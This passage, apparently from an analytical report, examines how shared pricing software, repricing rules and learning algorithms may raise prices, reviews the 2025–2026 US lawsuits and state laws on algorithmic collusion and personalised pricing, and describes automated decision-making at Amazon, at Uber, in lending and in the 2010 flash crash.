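In a straight-line fit, program A's prices rise by about 17 cents for every ten percentage points of adoption, while program B's fall by 1 cent, which is practically flat. Only program A's pattern looks like the product of an agreement.

The investigator would still have to check costs. If a crate cost $3.25 instead of $1 in the town where everyone uses program A, competing dairies would charge $5.50 there without any agreement. A positive result could also come from something the theory omits: programs that leave rivals out of their demand estimates can raise prices by mistake, and the mistake may grow as more firms use them. The test is better at casting doubt on an innocent explanation than at proving an agreement, and Harrington proposes it as one piece of circumstantial evidence among others. An authority with access to the program could learn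 more from an audit. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, suggests checking whether a higher adoption rate raises the program's prices under most demand conditions.

Harrington treats the German petrol study as a successful trial of the test, but the study fits the test only loosely. An agreement between two stations needs both of them, so a two-station market has no smaller agreement to compare it with, and Harrington says the test doesn't apply there. It can apply to markets with three stations, where two or all three might adopt the software. However, Clark and Ershov acknowledge that nobody observed which software the stations used, so the stations may not have shared a supplier. The apartment study fits better because it records the supplier and finds that rents rise with the local share of the same product.

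### Batteries that share bidding software

The clearest recent evidence on shared software comes from the Australian electricity market. Large batteries there charge when power is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, usually in the evening. Their owners set broad goals, such as how much risk to take, and software calculates and submits the bids. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two thirds of the battery capacity whose software supplier is known.

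In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) used data on every bid at five-minute intervals. Because the market follows published rules, he could change one battery's bid, recalculate the market price and see who would have gained or lost.

Suppose a battery is selling 50 megawatt-hours at $100 each and holding back another 10 that would be worth $80 each later. Selling those 10 now would lower the market price to $99. The owner would earn $190 more on them than by waiting and lose $50 on the original 50, for a net gain of $140. An owner who cares only about its own profit should sell. But if batteries with the same software and different owners are selling another 200 megawatt-hours, the lower price would cost those owners $200. Holding back therefore costs the first owner $140 but leaves the whole group $60 better off.

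Eschenbaum found that batteries passed up profitable sales like this in the evening peak. They behaved as if a dollar of profit for another firm's battery using the same software were worth about as much as a dollar of their own. This happened only where the software supplier controlled more than about 30% of the battery capacity that was close to setting the price. Above about 70%, a single owner usually had most of that capacity, so the test could not separate the effect of the software from that of ownership.

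As a check, Eschenbaum repeated the analysis with 500 comparable groups of batteries that didn't share software, and none explained the bids as well as the group that did. The main uncertainty is the value of stored energy, which he had to estimate, so there may have been a good reason to wait even where a battery appears to have missed a profit. But he calculates that hidden costs would have to be implausibly large to explain the pattern.

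The estimated cost to consumers is modest, about $5.5 million a year, assuming that nobody else would have changed their bids. Other firms received 83% of the profit that the batteries protected. A regulator who looked only at battery ownership would count these firms as independent competitors. Eschenbaum thinks it likely that owners rarely override the bids. If so, they keep formal authority over their batteries, but two software suppliers have much of the real authority over evening prices.

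Under a reform in July 2025, the market began to publish how much energy the batteries in each region held. Bids then followed scarcity more closely, which helps move power to the hours when people need it most. But the same information can also do harm, because bids from batteries with the same software moved more closely together.

### Sellers who reprice by rule

Online sellers often use software that responds to rivals' prices by fixed rules. Leon Musolff studied such software on Amazon in *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion* and described cycles in which sellers undercut one another until one raises its price and the others follow.

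Suppose two sellers offer the same phone case, and neither will go below $12. They start at $20 at midnight, and one of their pricing programs cuts the price by 10 cents every 15 minutes. The price reaches $12 after 20 hours and stays there until midnight, when one program goes back to $20 and the other follows just below. Customers pay about $15.33 on average over the day. Without the reset, the price would remain at $12. The programs appear to be competing fiercely at almost any time a shopper looks, because the increase that keeps the average high happens only at midnight.

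Eschenbaum counts Musolff's work as evidence that repricing software can raise market prices. Whether it does so in a particular market depends on how sellers set prices before they used it. If both sellers used to charge $18 and rarely changed their prices, the cycle would save customers money.

Brown and MacKay estimate that differences in repricing speed raised average prices for allergy drugs sold online by 5%. This figure also depends on the comparison, here with a model in which all the retailers reprice simultaneously. The study explains higher prices without collusion, so a test designed to detect an agreement could easily miss the effect. Its model also implies that pricing software can make retailer mergers raise prices more.

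### The case that the software helps

The most developed defence of shared pricing software concerns apartments and rests on a 2026 model by Luke Froeb, Steven Tschantz and Daniel Sokol. *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, by Doane, Froeb and colleagues, explains the model in plain terms. The paper starts with the size of the effect, putting Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate at about 1.5% of rent, whereas cartels typically overcharge by 10% or more.

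They say the figure is small because a building can't add flats. American apartments were 94.3% full in February 2026, so a building with 100 flats would have about six empty. If the building next door raises its rent and ten tenants want to move, only six can. Landlords in a nearly full market therefore take few tenants from one another, and an agreement to stop competing gains them little. Petrol stations can easily serve a rival's customers, which may be why the German effect was so much larger. Rents can still be high without coordination, because tenants in a nearly full city have few alternatives.

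More surprisingly, landlords in the model may compete harder if they can see each other's vacancies. Suppose two landlords who know only their own vacancies each charge $2,000. With shared data, each charges $2,100 when the other is full and $1,800 when both have empty flats. If the two situations are equally common, the average rent falls to $1,950. The average falls only because the cuts are larger than the increases, and they are larger in the model because a landlord who cuts the rent to fill empty flats provokes the other to do the same.

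Better forecasts can lower rents too. A landlord may leave a flat empty for a month, hoping for a tenant who will pay more. If software predicts that such a tenant is unlikely to come, the landlord has good reason to accept one offering $1,900 today.

Calder-Wang and Kim's results for the recession support part of this defence, because buildings with the software had lower rents and fewer empty flats. Their comparison of neighbourhoods counts against the rest. If sharing data made landlords compete harder, rents and vacancies should have been lower where the same program was more widely used, but both were higher. That comparison can't rule out differences in costs, but the defence's evidence on sharing vacancies is weaker, since it comes from a model and computer experiments. Froeb and Tschantz also disclose that they have worked as consultants on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

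According to Harrington's 2026 article, useful software can also make collusion easier. In the dairy example, a dairy earned 37 cents more by staying out than by using a program that set its price at $4.50. If the program also tracked demand well enough to add $1 to its user's profit, the dairy would adopt it. A more useful program can set a higher markup before firms abandon it, so proof that it forecasts well doesn't show that it leaves competition intact.

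The software can also benefit tenants in some years and harm them in others. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that landlords without it set markups about 49% above the level that would have maximised their own profit in 2009–2011, and 29% below it in 2016–2019. In Seattle in 2009, few buildings had the software, so coordination added little to rents, and quicker adjustment led its users to charge less than their neighbours. By 2019 many more buildings had it, and coordination and quicker adjustment were both raising their rents.

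## How competition and consumer law treat prices set by software

American cartel law punishes agreements between competitors but not high prices alone. It therefore treats landlords who agree on a high rent very differently from landlords whose programs arrive at the same rent separately, even though tenants pay the same amount. The law plainly forbids firms to agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement, but it hardly applies when each firm runs a program that learns on its own. The law is least settled when firms share one supplier's software, and most of the current lawsuits concern this arrangement.

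### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American cartel law of 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Suppose two petrol stations across the road from each other both charge $4.00 a gallon. If the owners agree by phone to charge $4.20, they break the law, and a court does not have to ask whether drivers were harmed. But if one owner raises her price to $4.20, hoping the other will follow, and he does, neither breaks the law. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is the form tacit collusion usually takes in court cases.

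Victims of price fixing rarely have direct evidence of an agreement, so courts let them prove one indirectly. Under *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a ruling by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, plaintiffs must show both similar prices and "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, or signs that rivals exchanged confidential information. Motive and odd conduct count for less in markets with only a few firms, where tacit collusion is easiest, because each firm may keep its price high simply for fear of starting a price war.

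### Firms that agree first

Firms that agree on prices are still liable when they use software to carry out the agreement. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to do this. The CMA's *AI and collusion*, which set out the agency's position in March 2026, calls such conduct unambiguously illegal.

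American law is the same. Each seller's ability to override the program makes no difference, because under an old Supreme Court rule firms fix prices when they agree on them, even if they don't always stick to the agreement.

### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Cendyn sells software that recommends room prices to casino hotels. Guests sued over its use in Las Vegas and Atlantic City, and two appeals courts reached opposite results.

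The Las Vegas case is *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Bea, 2025), which the Ninth Circuit decided on 15 August 2025. The guests first alleged that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the software, but a lower court found that they hadn't alleged enough facts to support this, and they dropped that allegation on appeal. The Ninth Circuit therefore decided only whether each hotel's separate licence with Cendyn restrained competition, and held that it did not. Judge Bea compares Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels that gamblers like to sleep late. Each hotel may then charge extra for a late checkout, but each still wants to win guests from the others. The hotels also remained free to reject the recommended prices.

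The comparison suits advice about customers better than software that reacts to rivals. In Brown and MacKay's model, a program that responds quickly to every price cut makes cutting prices less worthwhile, even if each firm bought its software independently and shares no data.

Bea notes that the court's analysis might have been different if Cendyn had shared hotels' confidential information with their rivals. The court also did not decide whether a firm may let an outsider make binding pricing decisions for it. In *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, objected that the ruling would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 20 April 2026.

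In the Atlantic City case, the Third Circuit revived a similar lawsuit on 29 July 2026. At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks only whether they make an agreement plausible. The guests allege that:

- the hotels continuously sent Cendyn their private prices and occupancy, and the software used everyone's data to recommend each hotel's price;
- each hotel knew that the others were doing this;
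- the hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations, and Cendyn scored them on how often they overrode it;
- a Cendyn executive urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

They also point out that casino hotels have an unusual reason to fill their rooms, since guests gamble. Yet in 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The court wrote that it could think of no explanation other than collusion for hotels keeping prices up this way.

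There are other possible explanations. American consumer prices rose by about 14% between 2019 and 2022, so the real increase in room prices was closer to 9%. According to the court's footnote, the casinos' share of the industry's revenue fell from about 72% in 2017 to 55% in 2019, while the share from rooms rose from 11% to 19%. Higher room prices could have caused that shift, but it could also mean that hotels had less reason to sell rooms cheaply. The 90% figure is weak evidence too. The family-run hotels that Garcia and colleagues studied also copied most recommendations when they changed a price, and limited attention explained this well enough. The plaintiffs will have to prove much more as the case continues.

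### Where courts are drawing the line

The two complaints differed mainly in their claims about data. The Las Vegas guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential information to set another's price. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that a claim can survive only if competitors pooled such information and the software used it to recommend prices.

Pooling competitors' data may not be enough for a case to proceed if the software doesn't also recommend prices. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* describes two rulings from the same federal court in Illinois. In June 2025 the court allowed a case against MultiPlan, whose platform allegedly pooled health insurers' data and recommended what they should pay doctors. In December it dismissed a case against Datacomp, which allegedly distributed mobile-home parks' confidential rents but did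 not recommend what to charge.

American enforcement agencies want a broader rule. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), the agencies argue that a supplier can invite competitors to act together, and that each competitor can accept by signing up, without contacting the others.

Testing whether pricing software uses confidential data is practical because investigators can check what went into the program. But this test can miss software that raises prices using public information. German petrol prices are public by law, and margins rose where every station appeared to have adopted pricing software.

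### What the RealPage settlement lets the software do

RealPage, the company behind the rent software in Calder-Wang and Kim's study, faces the longest-running cases. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement that, according to Morrison Foerster, would bar RealPage from using competitors' non-public data to determine rents and would limit how it trains its models with lease data less than 12 months old. The settlement would also require RealPage to change features that push landlords to accept recommendations or that favour increases over cuts.

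RealPage can still recommend rents to landlords who compete with one another. If the building next door privately signed ten leases last week at $1,600, RealPage can't use those leases to recommend a rent to your landlord, but it can use the rents that the neighbour advertises. It can also train its model on leases from two years ago to learn how tenants respond to prices.

If rents rose because landlords pooled current data, the settlement should lower them. It will do less if rents rose because the programs underestimate how readily tenants move, an explanation Calder-Wang and Kim also allow for.

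Three large landlords, Cortland, Greystar and LivCor, settled with the Justice Department during 2025. In June 2026, LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. These settlements don't establish whether RealPage's software fixed rents, and the company denies breaking the law. Several states told a federal court in September that the Justice Department's deal with RealPage does not end their own claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. A judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date for Washington, D.C.'s case, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

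### The 2026 suits over petrol and hamburgers

Two newer lawsuits, both at an early stage, also concern shared software. What follows are allegations.

On 22 June 2026, California drivers sued Kalibrate, a British supplier of fuel-pricing software, and companies including Marathon, Circle K, BP and Walmart. The drivers allege that stations gave Kalibrate confidential costs and sales volumes, and that the software discouraged them from undercutting one another (Rico, 2026, *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says*). A "restoration" tool allegedly helped nearly all the stations in an area raise prices sharply at about the same time. The alleged increases resemble the price resets that Musolff found among sellers on Amazon, except that here one supplier would be organising them.

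The drivers claim that the software added as much as 22 cents to a gallon of petrol, and that each extra cent costs Californians $134 million a year (Insurance Journal, 2026). The total would reach nearly $3 billion a year only if every station in the state added the full 22 cents, and the defendants run about 1,700 stations.

In early October, customers sued McDonald's in Chicago. Independent owners run 95% of the company's American restaurants, according to Claims Journal's *AI Pricing Lawsuit Against McDonald's Raises New Antitrust Questions* (2026). The customers allege that McDonald's presses these owners to follow its "pricing engine" or risk losing their franchises. McDonald's replies that franchisees set their own prices and that AI doesn't set the price of a Big Mac.

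If the allegation is true, the owners' right to choose their prices may have little practical effect, and a court might have to consider the question about binding delegation that the Ninth Circuit left open. But Daniel Francis, a law professor at New York University, doubts that the restaurants compete with each other at all. He thinks they compete with other chains, and that an algorithm doesn't change that.

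### New laws on shared algorithms

California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method "used by two or more persons, that uses competitor data" to recommend or influence a price. The data can be public, so a program that reads competitors' posted prices could qualify. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing someone else to adopt its recommended price. It does not ban the algorithms outright, though news reports often say it does. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, since plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. The Kalibrate suit, among the first under the law, covers purchases since June 2022, so California's older antitrust rules will probably govern most of that period.

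New York went further, but only for rents, with a law that has applied since 15 December 2025. Under its central provision, quoted in Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025), a landlord enters an unlawful agreement by setting rents "knowingly or with reckless disregard" on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". Broadly, that means software that analyses information from several landlords. The statute treats this conduct as an agreement, so plaintiffs don't have to prove one separately, as they do elsewhere. Connecticut restricted rent-setting software from January 2026, with an exception for public data.

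RealPage challenged New York's rent software law as a violation of free speech, and in September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked part of it. The judge found RealPage "marginally" likely to win, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that New York's attorney general asked the court to reconsider and that RealPage opposed the request.

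Britain has relied on its existing law. The Competition and Markets Authority warns firms that they may break it if a rival's confidential information influences a recommended price, even if they never see the information. In a market investigation, the authority can also impose remedies for coordination without establishing whether firms reached any understanding.

| Measure | Firms agree, then automate | Firms share a supplier | Programs learn independently |
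|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | Yes | If there is evidence of an agreement, such as pooled confidential data | No |
| RealPage settlement | Only through limits on RealPage | Limits what RealPage's software may do | No |
| California's AB 325 | Yes | If there is a conspiracy or coercion | No |
| New York's rent law, partly blocked | Yes, for rents | Yes, for rents, without proof that landlords agreed | No |
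| UK competition law | Yes | Yes, if confidential data pass between rivals | Possibly, through a market investigation |

### Should high prices be illegal without an agreement?

One argument for changing the law is that customers lose as much from tacit collusion as from a cartel. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, argued long before pricing software that tacit collusion is already an agreement. By his reasoning, the owner in the petrol example who puts $4.20 on her sign makes an offer, and the owner who matches it accepts.

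Donald Turner, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, saw no workable remedy for competitors matching each other's prices without an agreement. A judge can't set a reasonable price for a petrol station every morning or order its owner to ignore the price a rival posts across the road.

In *New Technologies, Old Assumptions*, Fisher (2026) of the American Antitrust Institute replies that software changes this, because a judge can order firms to stop using a shared program that keeps prices above the competitive level. Fisher also argues that courts were lenient toward tacit collusion because they thought it was unstable, and that software can make it last.

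The remedy is convincing for shared software but much less so for separate programs, because a court would have to tell each firm what its program may do. The court could ban programs from using rivals' past prices, a change that restored roughly competitive prices in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. But the ban might also stop a shop from matching a rival's discount, and it might not prevent high prices, since Asker and colleagues' programs reached them without any strategy for punishing rivals.

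There are also reasons to leave independent pricing alone. A manager who buys a program and tells it to maximise profit has acted as firms in a competitive market are expected to, and she may be unable to know that the program has learned to avoid price wars. Courts would have to work out what the competitive price would have been, which is hard even for researchers with years of data. A court that got it wrong could punish a firm that raised its prices only because its costs had risen.

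The International Center for Law & Economics asked in the Atlantic City case whether petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet formulas would be breaking the law. The Third Circuit answered that the hotels allegedly did much more. The center also cites research by Miklós-Thal and Tucker which found that better demand forecasts can make firms more tempted to undercut each other, so a rule that deters firms from using software could raise some prices.

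It would be premature to fine firms for what their separate programs learned. Most of the evidence that programs learn to collude on their own comes from simulations, and in real markets it is hard to tell collusion from better forecasting. A power like the CMA's seems better suited. It lets a regulator act on high prices without first finding anyone at fault, although the regulator must still show that competition is working badly.

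### Different prices for different people

Software can also set a separate price for each customer. A firm can do this without involving any competitor, so cartel law barely applies. The measures below do not cover any of the three kinds of coordination. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the American consumer protection and competition agency, defines personalised pricing as using personal data to set prices based on what a company believes a person is willing to spend.

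Personalised pricing can help or hurt customers. Suppose headphones cost a shop $40, Ben would pay up to $90 for them and Ann would pay up to $60. If the shop must charge one price, it charges $90 and Ann goes without. With personalised prices, Ann can buy them for $60. But if Ann would pay up to $70, the shop's most profitable single price is $70, and personalised pricing only raises Ben's price to $90.

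Since 1 October 2026, Maryland has banned food retailers and delivery services from using customers' personal data to charge them higher food prices, according to Skadden's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026). A shop might try to get round this by raising its ordinary prices and giving most customers a personal discount, so the ban's effect largely depends on which price the courts treat as the normal one.

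Since November 2025, New York has required companies to disclose when an algorithm sets a price using the customer's personal data. A federal judge dismissed the National Retail Federation's free-speech challenge to that rule, according to Retail Insight Network. The legislature has also passed a bill to ban individualised prices for certain products and services. The bill went to the governor in June 2026, according to Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*, and was still awaiting a signature in August.

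Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), says the agency has no authority to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. Instead, the FTC proposed a policy in August that companies should disclose personalised prices, and the kinds of data behind them, wherever customers wouldn't expect their data to affect the price. According to the policy, as quoted in FoodNavigator's *Feds threaten prosecution over undisclosed digital surveillance pricing* (2026), failing to disclose this is likely to be unfair or deceptive. Disclosure would tell customers that their price is personal, but not whether others pay less.

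On 28 October the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. They are Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Orders 9 Companies to Explain Personalized Pricing* (2026). The FTC is conducting a study and has not accused any of them of breaking the law. It is also asking the ride-sharing and delivery companies whether they base pay offers on a driver's phone use or record of accepting past offers. If they do, a driver who often accepts low offers could receive lower ones. The companies have 45 days to reply, until about mid-December.

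## How software allocates stock, work, credit and investment

Pricing software affects who gets a product by changing who is willing to buy it. Other business software allocates more directly. It decides which goods a warehouse holds, which driver gets a trip, who receives a loan and how quickly an investor's shares are offered for sale. People can still intervene in each case, but often without being directly involved in the individual decision.

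| Case | What goes in | What the system decides | What people can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at Amazon | Past sales, delivery times, suppliers' offers | How much to order, where to store it, which promotions to accept | The targets and forecasting methods; a single order, if they can justify it |
| Trips at Uber | Pick-up and drop-off points, time, risk of cancellation, undisclosed factors | Who gets the trip, what the passenger pays, what the driver earns | Uber can change the formula; a driver can refuse a trip or log off |
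| Consumer credit | Income, debts, repayment history | Whether to approve, refuse or refer the applicant to a person | The cut-off, borderline cases, appeals |
| Share trading | Prices, trading volume, a customer's order | When, where and how fast to trade | The original order, the limits, the off switch |

### Ordering stock at Amazon

Amazon's vendor managers used to decide how much of a brand's products to buy, negotiate the price and choose which warehouses should hold them. According to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an extract from a book by Alex Kantrowitz, the company's leaders began to ask in 2012 whether software could do this work instead. Textbook machine-learning methods worked for perhaps 1,000 popular products, but Amazon had 20 million, many of which sold only occasionally. Its researchers tested each new formula by simulating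 the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what happened under the managers.

Amazon's forecasts first appeared on managers' screens as advice. In 2015, under a programme called Hands off the Wheel, the software began to act on them, and senior executives set targets for the share of actions that no employee touched. Managers could still override the software, sometimes with good reason, for example when a brand told them about an advertising campaign that the forecast didn't include. But they had to justify doing so, and the push to automate made them reluctant, according to former and current employees in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018). Overrides took time and could count against a manager, and some needed approval from a more senior one.

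Around 2016, software also took over setting the terms of "lightning deals", Amazon's short promotions. A handbag maker that used to phone its vendor manager now entered its offer in an online portal, which determined whether Amazon would accept the deal and how many units it would buy. The supplier could change its offer but had no person to negotiate with.

There is little public evidence on how much better the software orders than the managers did. Elaine Kwon, a former vendor manager, told the Los Angeles Times that it's "a better model", but neither account gives figures. The published research compares newer software with older software. *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), by Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, reports that a system trained by reinforcement learning outperformed newsvendor methods like the one in the milk example, in simulations and in real use.

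*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports three trials of a learned ordering system at "a large e-retailer", each covering thousands of products for several months. The existing system used a base-stock rule, which orders enough to bring stock up to a target. If the target is 500 units, with 180 in the warehouse and 120 on the way, it orders 200. In the first trial, the learned system held 15.2% less stock, with no significant change in the reward it was trained to maximise. A different version raised the reward by 3.5% and 2.7% in the other two trials, while holding 11.1% and 3.3% more stock. Gains of that size are worth a lot to a large retailer, but the trials compared the learned system with the existing system, so they don't show what the firm gained or lost by taking the decision away from people.

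Some developers now build the older rules into the learned systems. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in full use on Tmall, Alibaba's shopping platform. Its training draws on ideas such as the base-stock target, mainly because this speeds up development and improves results. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) adds that building in known features of good ordering policies can make a system easier to interpret. A manager who sees a target of 500 can at least ask why it isn't 300, which is harder if she sees only an order for 200.

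### Trips and pay at Uber

Uber's software chooses which driver to offer a trip and sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay. In Britain, the fare used to depend on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed 25%. In early 2023, Uber began to introduce "dynamic pricing", under which the fare and the driver's pay vary separately. A driver who used to get £15 from a £20 trip might now get £10 or £19, and the app doesn't show him what the passenger paid.

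Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, studied the change with data that 258 British drivers had obtained from Uber under data protection law. The data cover 1.5 million trips. These are the average hourly figures, adjusted for inflation but before fuel, insurance and other costs:

| How the hours are counted | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
|---|---|---|
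| All time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Only time on a trip or driving to a pick-up | £37.01 | £35.91 |

Dividing the first row by the second gives the share of available time that drivers spent on jobs, which fell from about 60% before the change to 53% after it. Longer waits therefore account for roughly four fifths of the fall in hourly pay, and lower pay for time on the job accounts for the rest. The dispatch software might have caused the longer waits, but so might an influx of new drivers, which some drivers blamed. Uber has little reason to limit the number of drivers, because it doesn't pay them for waiting.

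Uber's median cut rose from 25% to 29%, but its mean cut stayed at 25%. Its revenue per hour of driving, after paying the driver, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. Revenue could rise while the mean cut stayed the same because Uber took a larger share of expensive trips. For example, if it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £30 fare, its average cut is 25%, but it keeps £13 of the £40, or almost a third.

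The effects also differed between drivers. Of the 114 who drove throughout the year before and the year after, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The two groups had similar pay beforehand, and neither experience nor hours worked clearly explained the difference.

Binns and colleagues also tested whether drivers could still predict what a trip would pay. They trained statistical models on more than 60 facts about each trip, such as its distance and the time of day. Models trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay very poorly, which the researchers take as a sign that drivers' accumulated knowledge had lost its value. This evidence is less convincing than the evidence on waiting. A model trained on 2017 trips predicted 2023 pay fairly well, so some of the failures may come from unstable models. Models trained on 2023 trips also worked well for 2024, so drivers could probably learn the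 new pattern in time.

The drivers who asked for their data may have been unhappier than most of Uber's roughly 100,000 drivers in Britain. The study also can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand or in the number of drivers. Uber replied that it did not "recognise the figures" and that British drivers took home over £1 billion in the first quarter of 2025, up from a year earlier, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). The increase doesn't contradict the study, since total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer. Uber could settle much of the dispute by publishing hourly pay for all its drivers, with waiting time included.

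A second study, by Len Sherman of Columbia Business School, found that Uber's cut rose from about 32% when it introduced a similar system in the United States in 2022 to over 42% by the end of 2024. Those figures come from 24,532 trips by a single driver, so they may not be typical. Uber replied in The Guardian's *Second study finds Uber used opaque algorithm to dramatically boost profits* (2025) that its pricing balances supply and demand and doesn't use riders' or drivers' personal characteristics.

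In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange, the organisation that helped the British drivers get their data, sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries. It commissioned the consultancy Oxera to estimate their losses. Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reports that Oxera estimated that affected British drivers' hourly pay fell by £3.44 in real terms, close to the £3.14 in the table. The similarity is weaker confirmation than a match between independent estimates would be, because Worker Info Exchange had a role in both.

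Software can also cut a driver off from work. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over automated suspensions between 2018 and 2022, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The software suspended some drivers for suspected detours to inflate fares. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data regulator CNIL, no human took part in the decisions. Uber is appealing and says such suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent ones.

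### Deciding who gets a loan

A lender's software typically estimates the probability p that an applicant will default, then compares it with a cut-off. Suppose a $1,000 loan earns the lender $120 if the borrower repays it and loses $600 if she doesn't. Lending is profitable on average if

120 × (1 − p) > 600 × p,

so the lender should approve anyone whose p is below one sixth, or about 16.7%. If it raised the interest rate so that a repaid loan earned $150, the cut-off would rise to 20%. A manager who never sees an application can therefore admit or exclude thousands of borrowers by changing one number. A loan officer may handle only the borderline cases, say those between 15% and 18%.

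Automated loan approval can raise a lender's profits. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams report a randomised experiment at a car-loan company in which loans approved by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than those approved by people and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

How automation affects who gets credit depends on which task the software takes over. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) studied the loans that the American government guaranteed for small businesses during the pandemic. Online lenders with automated systems made about 17% of these loans but more than half of those to Black-owned businesses. Traditional banks also lent more to Black-owned businesses when they automated their processing. Automation made small loans worthwhile for lenders and gave staff fewer chances to act on prejudice. But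 lenders in this programme bore no credit risk, so the study shows the effects of automating paperwork but not of using software to predict default.

Many American mortgage lenders run applications through underwriting software from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy mortgages. The software doesn't use race, but Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo found in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that it approved minority applicants less often. Those applicants tended to have lower credit scores and higher debts. Such differences in risk explained most of the gap in refusals by lenders, leaving one to two percentage points unexplained. There was therefore little sign that loan officers were adding much discrimination of their own, but software that accurately predicts default will also reproduce existing differences in applicants' wealth and credit history.

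A more accurate credit model won't necessarily help the applicants whom the old one served badly. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) applied an older statistical model and a machine-learning model to the same American mortgage records. The machine-learning model predicted default better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white borrowers to benefit from the switch. The study simulated lenders' decisions, and actual lenders could set their cut-offs differently.

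All such research has incomplete data, because a lender learns whether the people it approved repaid but not whether those it refused would have. If its software wrongly rates everyone in some trade as risky, the lender refuses them all and never collects the evidence that would correct the error. The lender can find out by approving a few applicants it rates as high-risk at random, but it loses money on those who default.

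### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In financial markets, people usually decide what to buy or sell, and software decides how to carry out the trade. The flash crash began after people at a large investment fund decided to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the fund against a fall in share prices.

According to the report by the US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the fund gave the job to a program at 2:32 pm. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how little time the sale took. It would try to sell 1,800 contracts after a minute in which traders exchanged 20,000, and 9,000 after a minute in which they exchanged 100,000.

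High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts. They avoid holding much for long, so they soon began selling, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Volume rose, although hardly anyone was buying to keep, and the higher volume made the selling program sell faster. It sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the same fund had taken more than five hours to make a sale of this size, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took price and time into account.

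Share indices fell by another 5% to 6% within minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Their price then steadied and began to recover. Many firms had meanwhile paused their trading systems in the stock market, leaving so few serious offers that some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below the shares' earlier prices.

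*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses records of every trade in the futures contracts, including the account behind each one. It concludes that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash and behaved much as they had on the preceding days. Such a crash is harder to prevent because it can happen without any program malfunctioning. Each program did roughly what its owner wanted, but nobody had tested how the programs would behave together.

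### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

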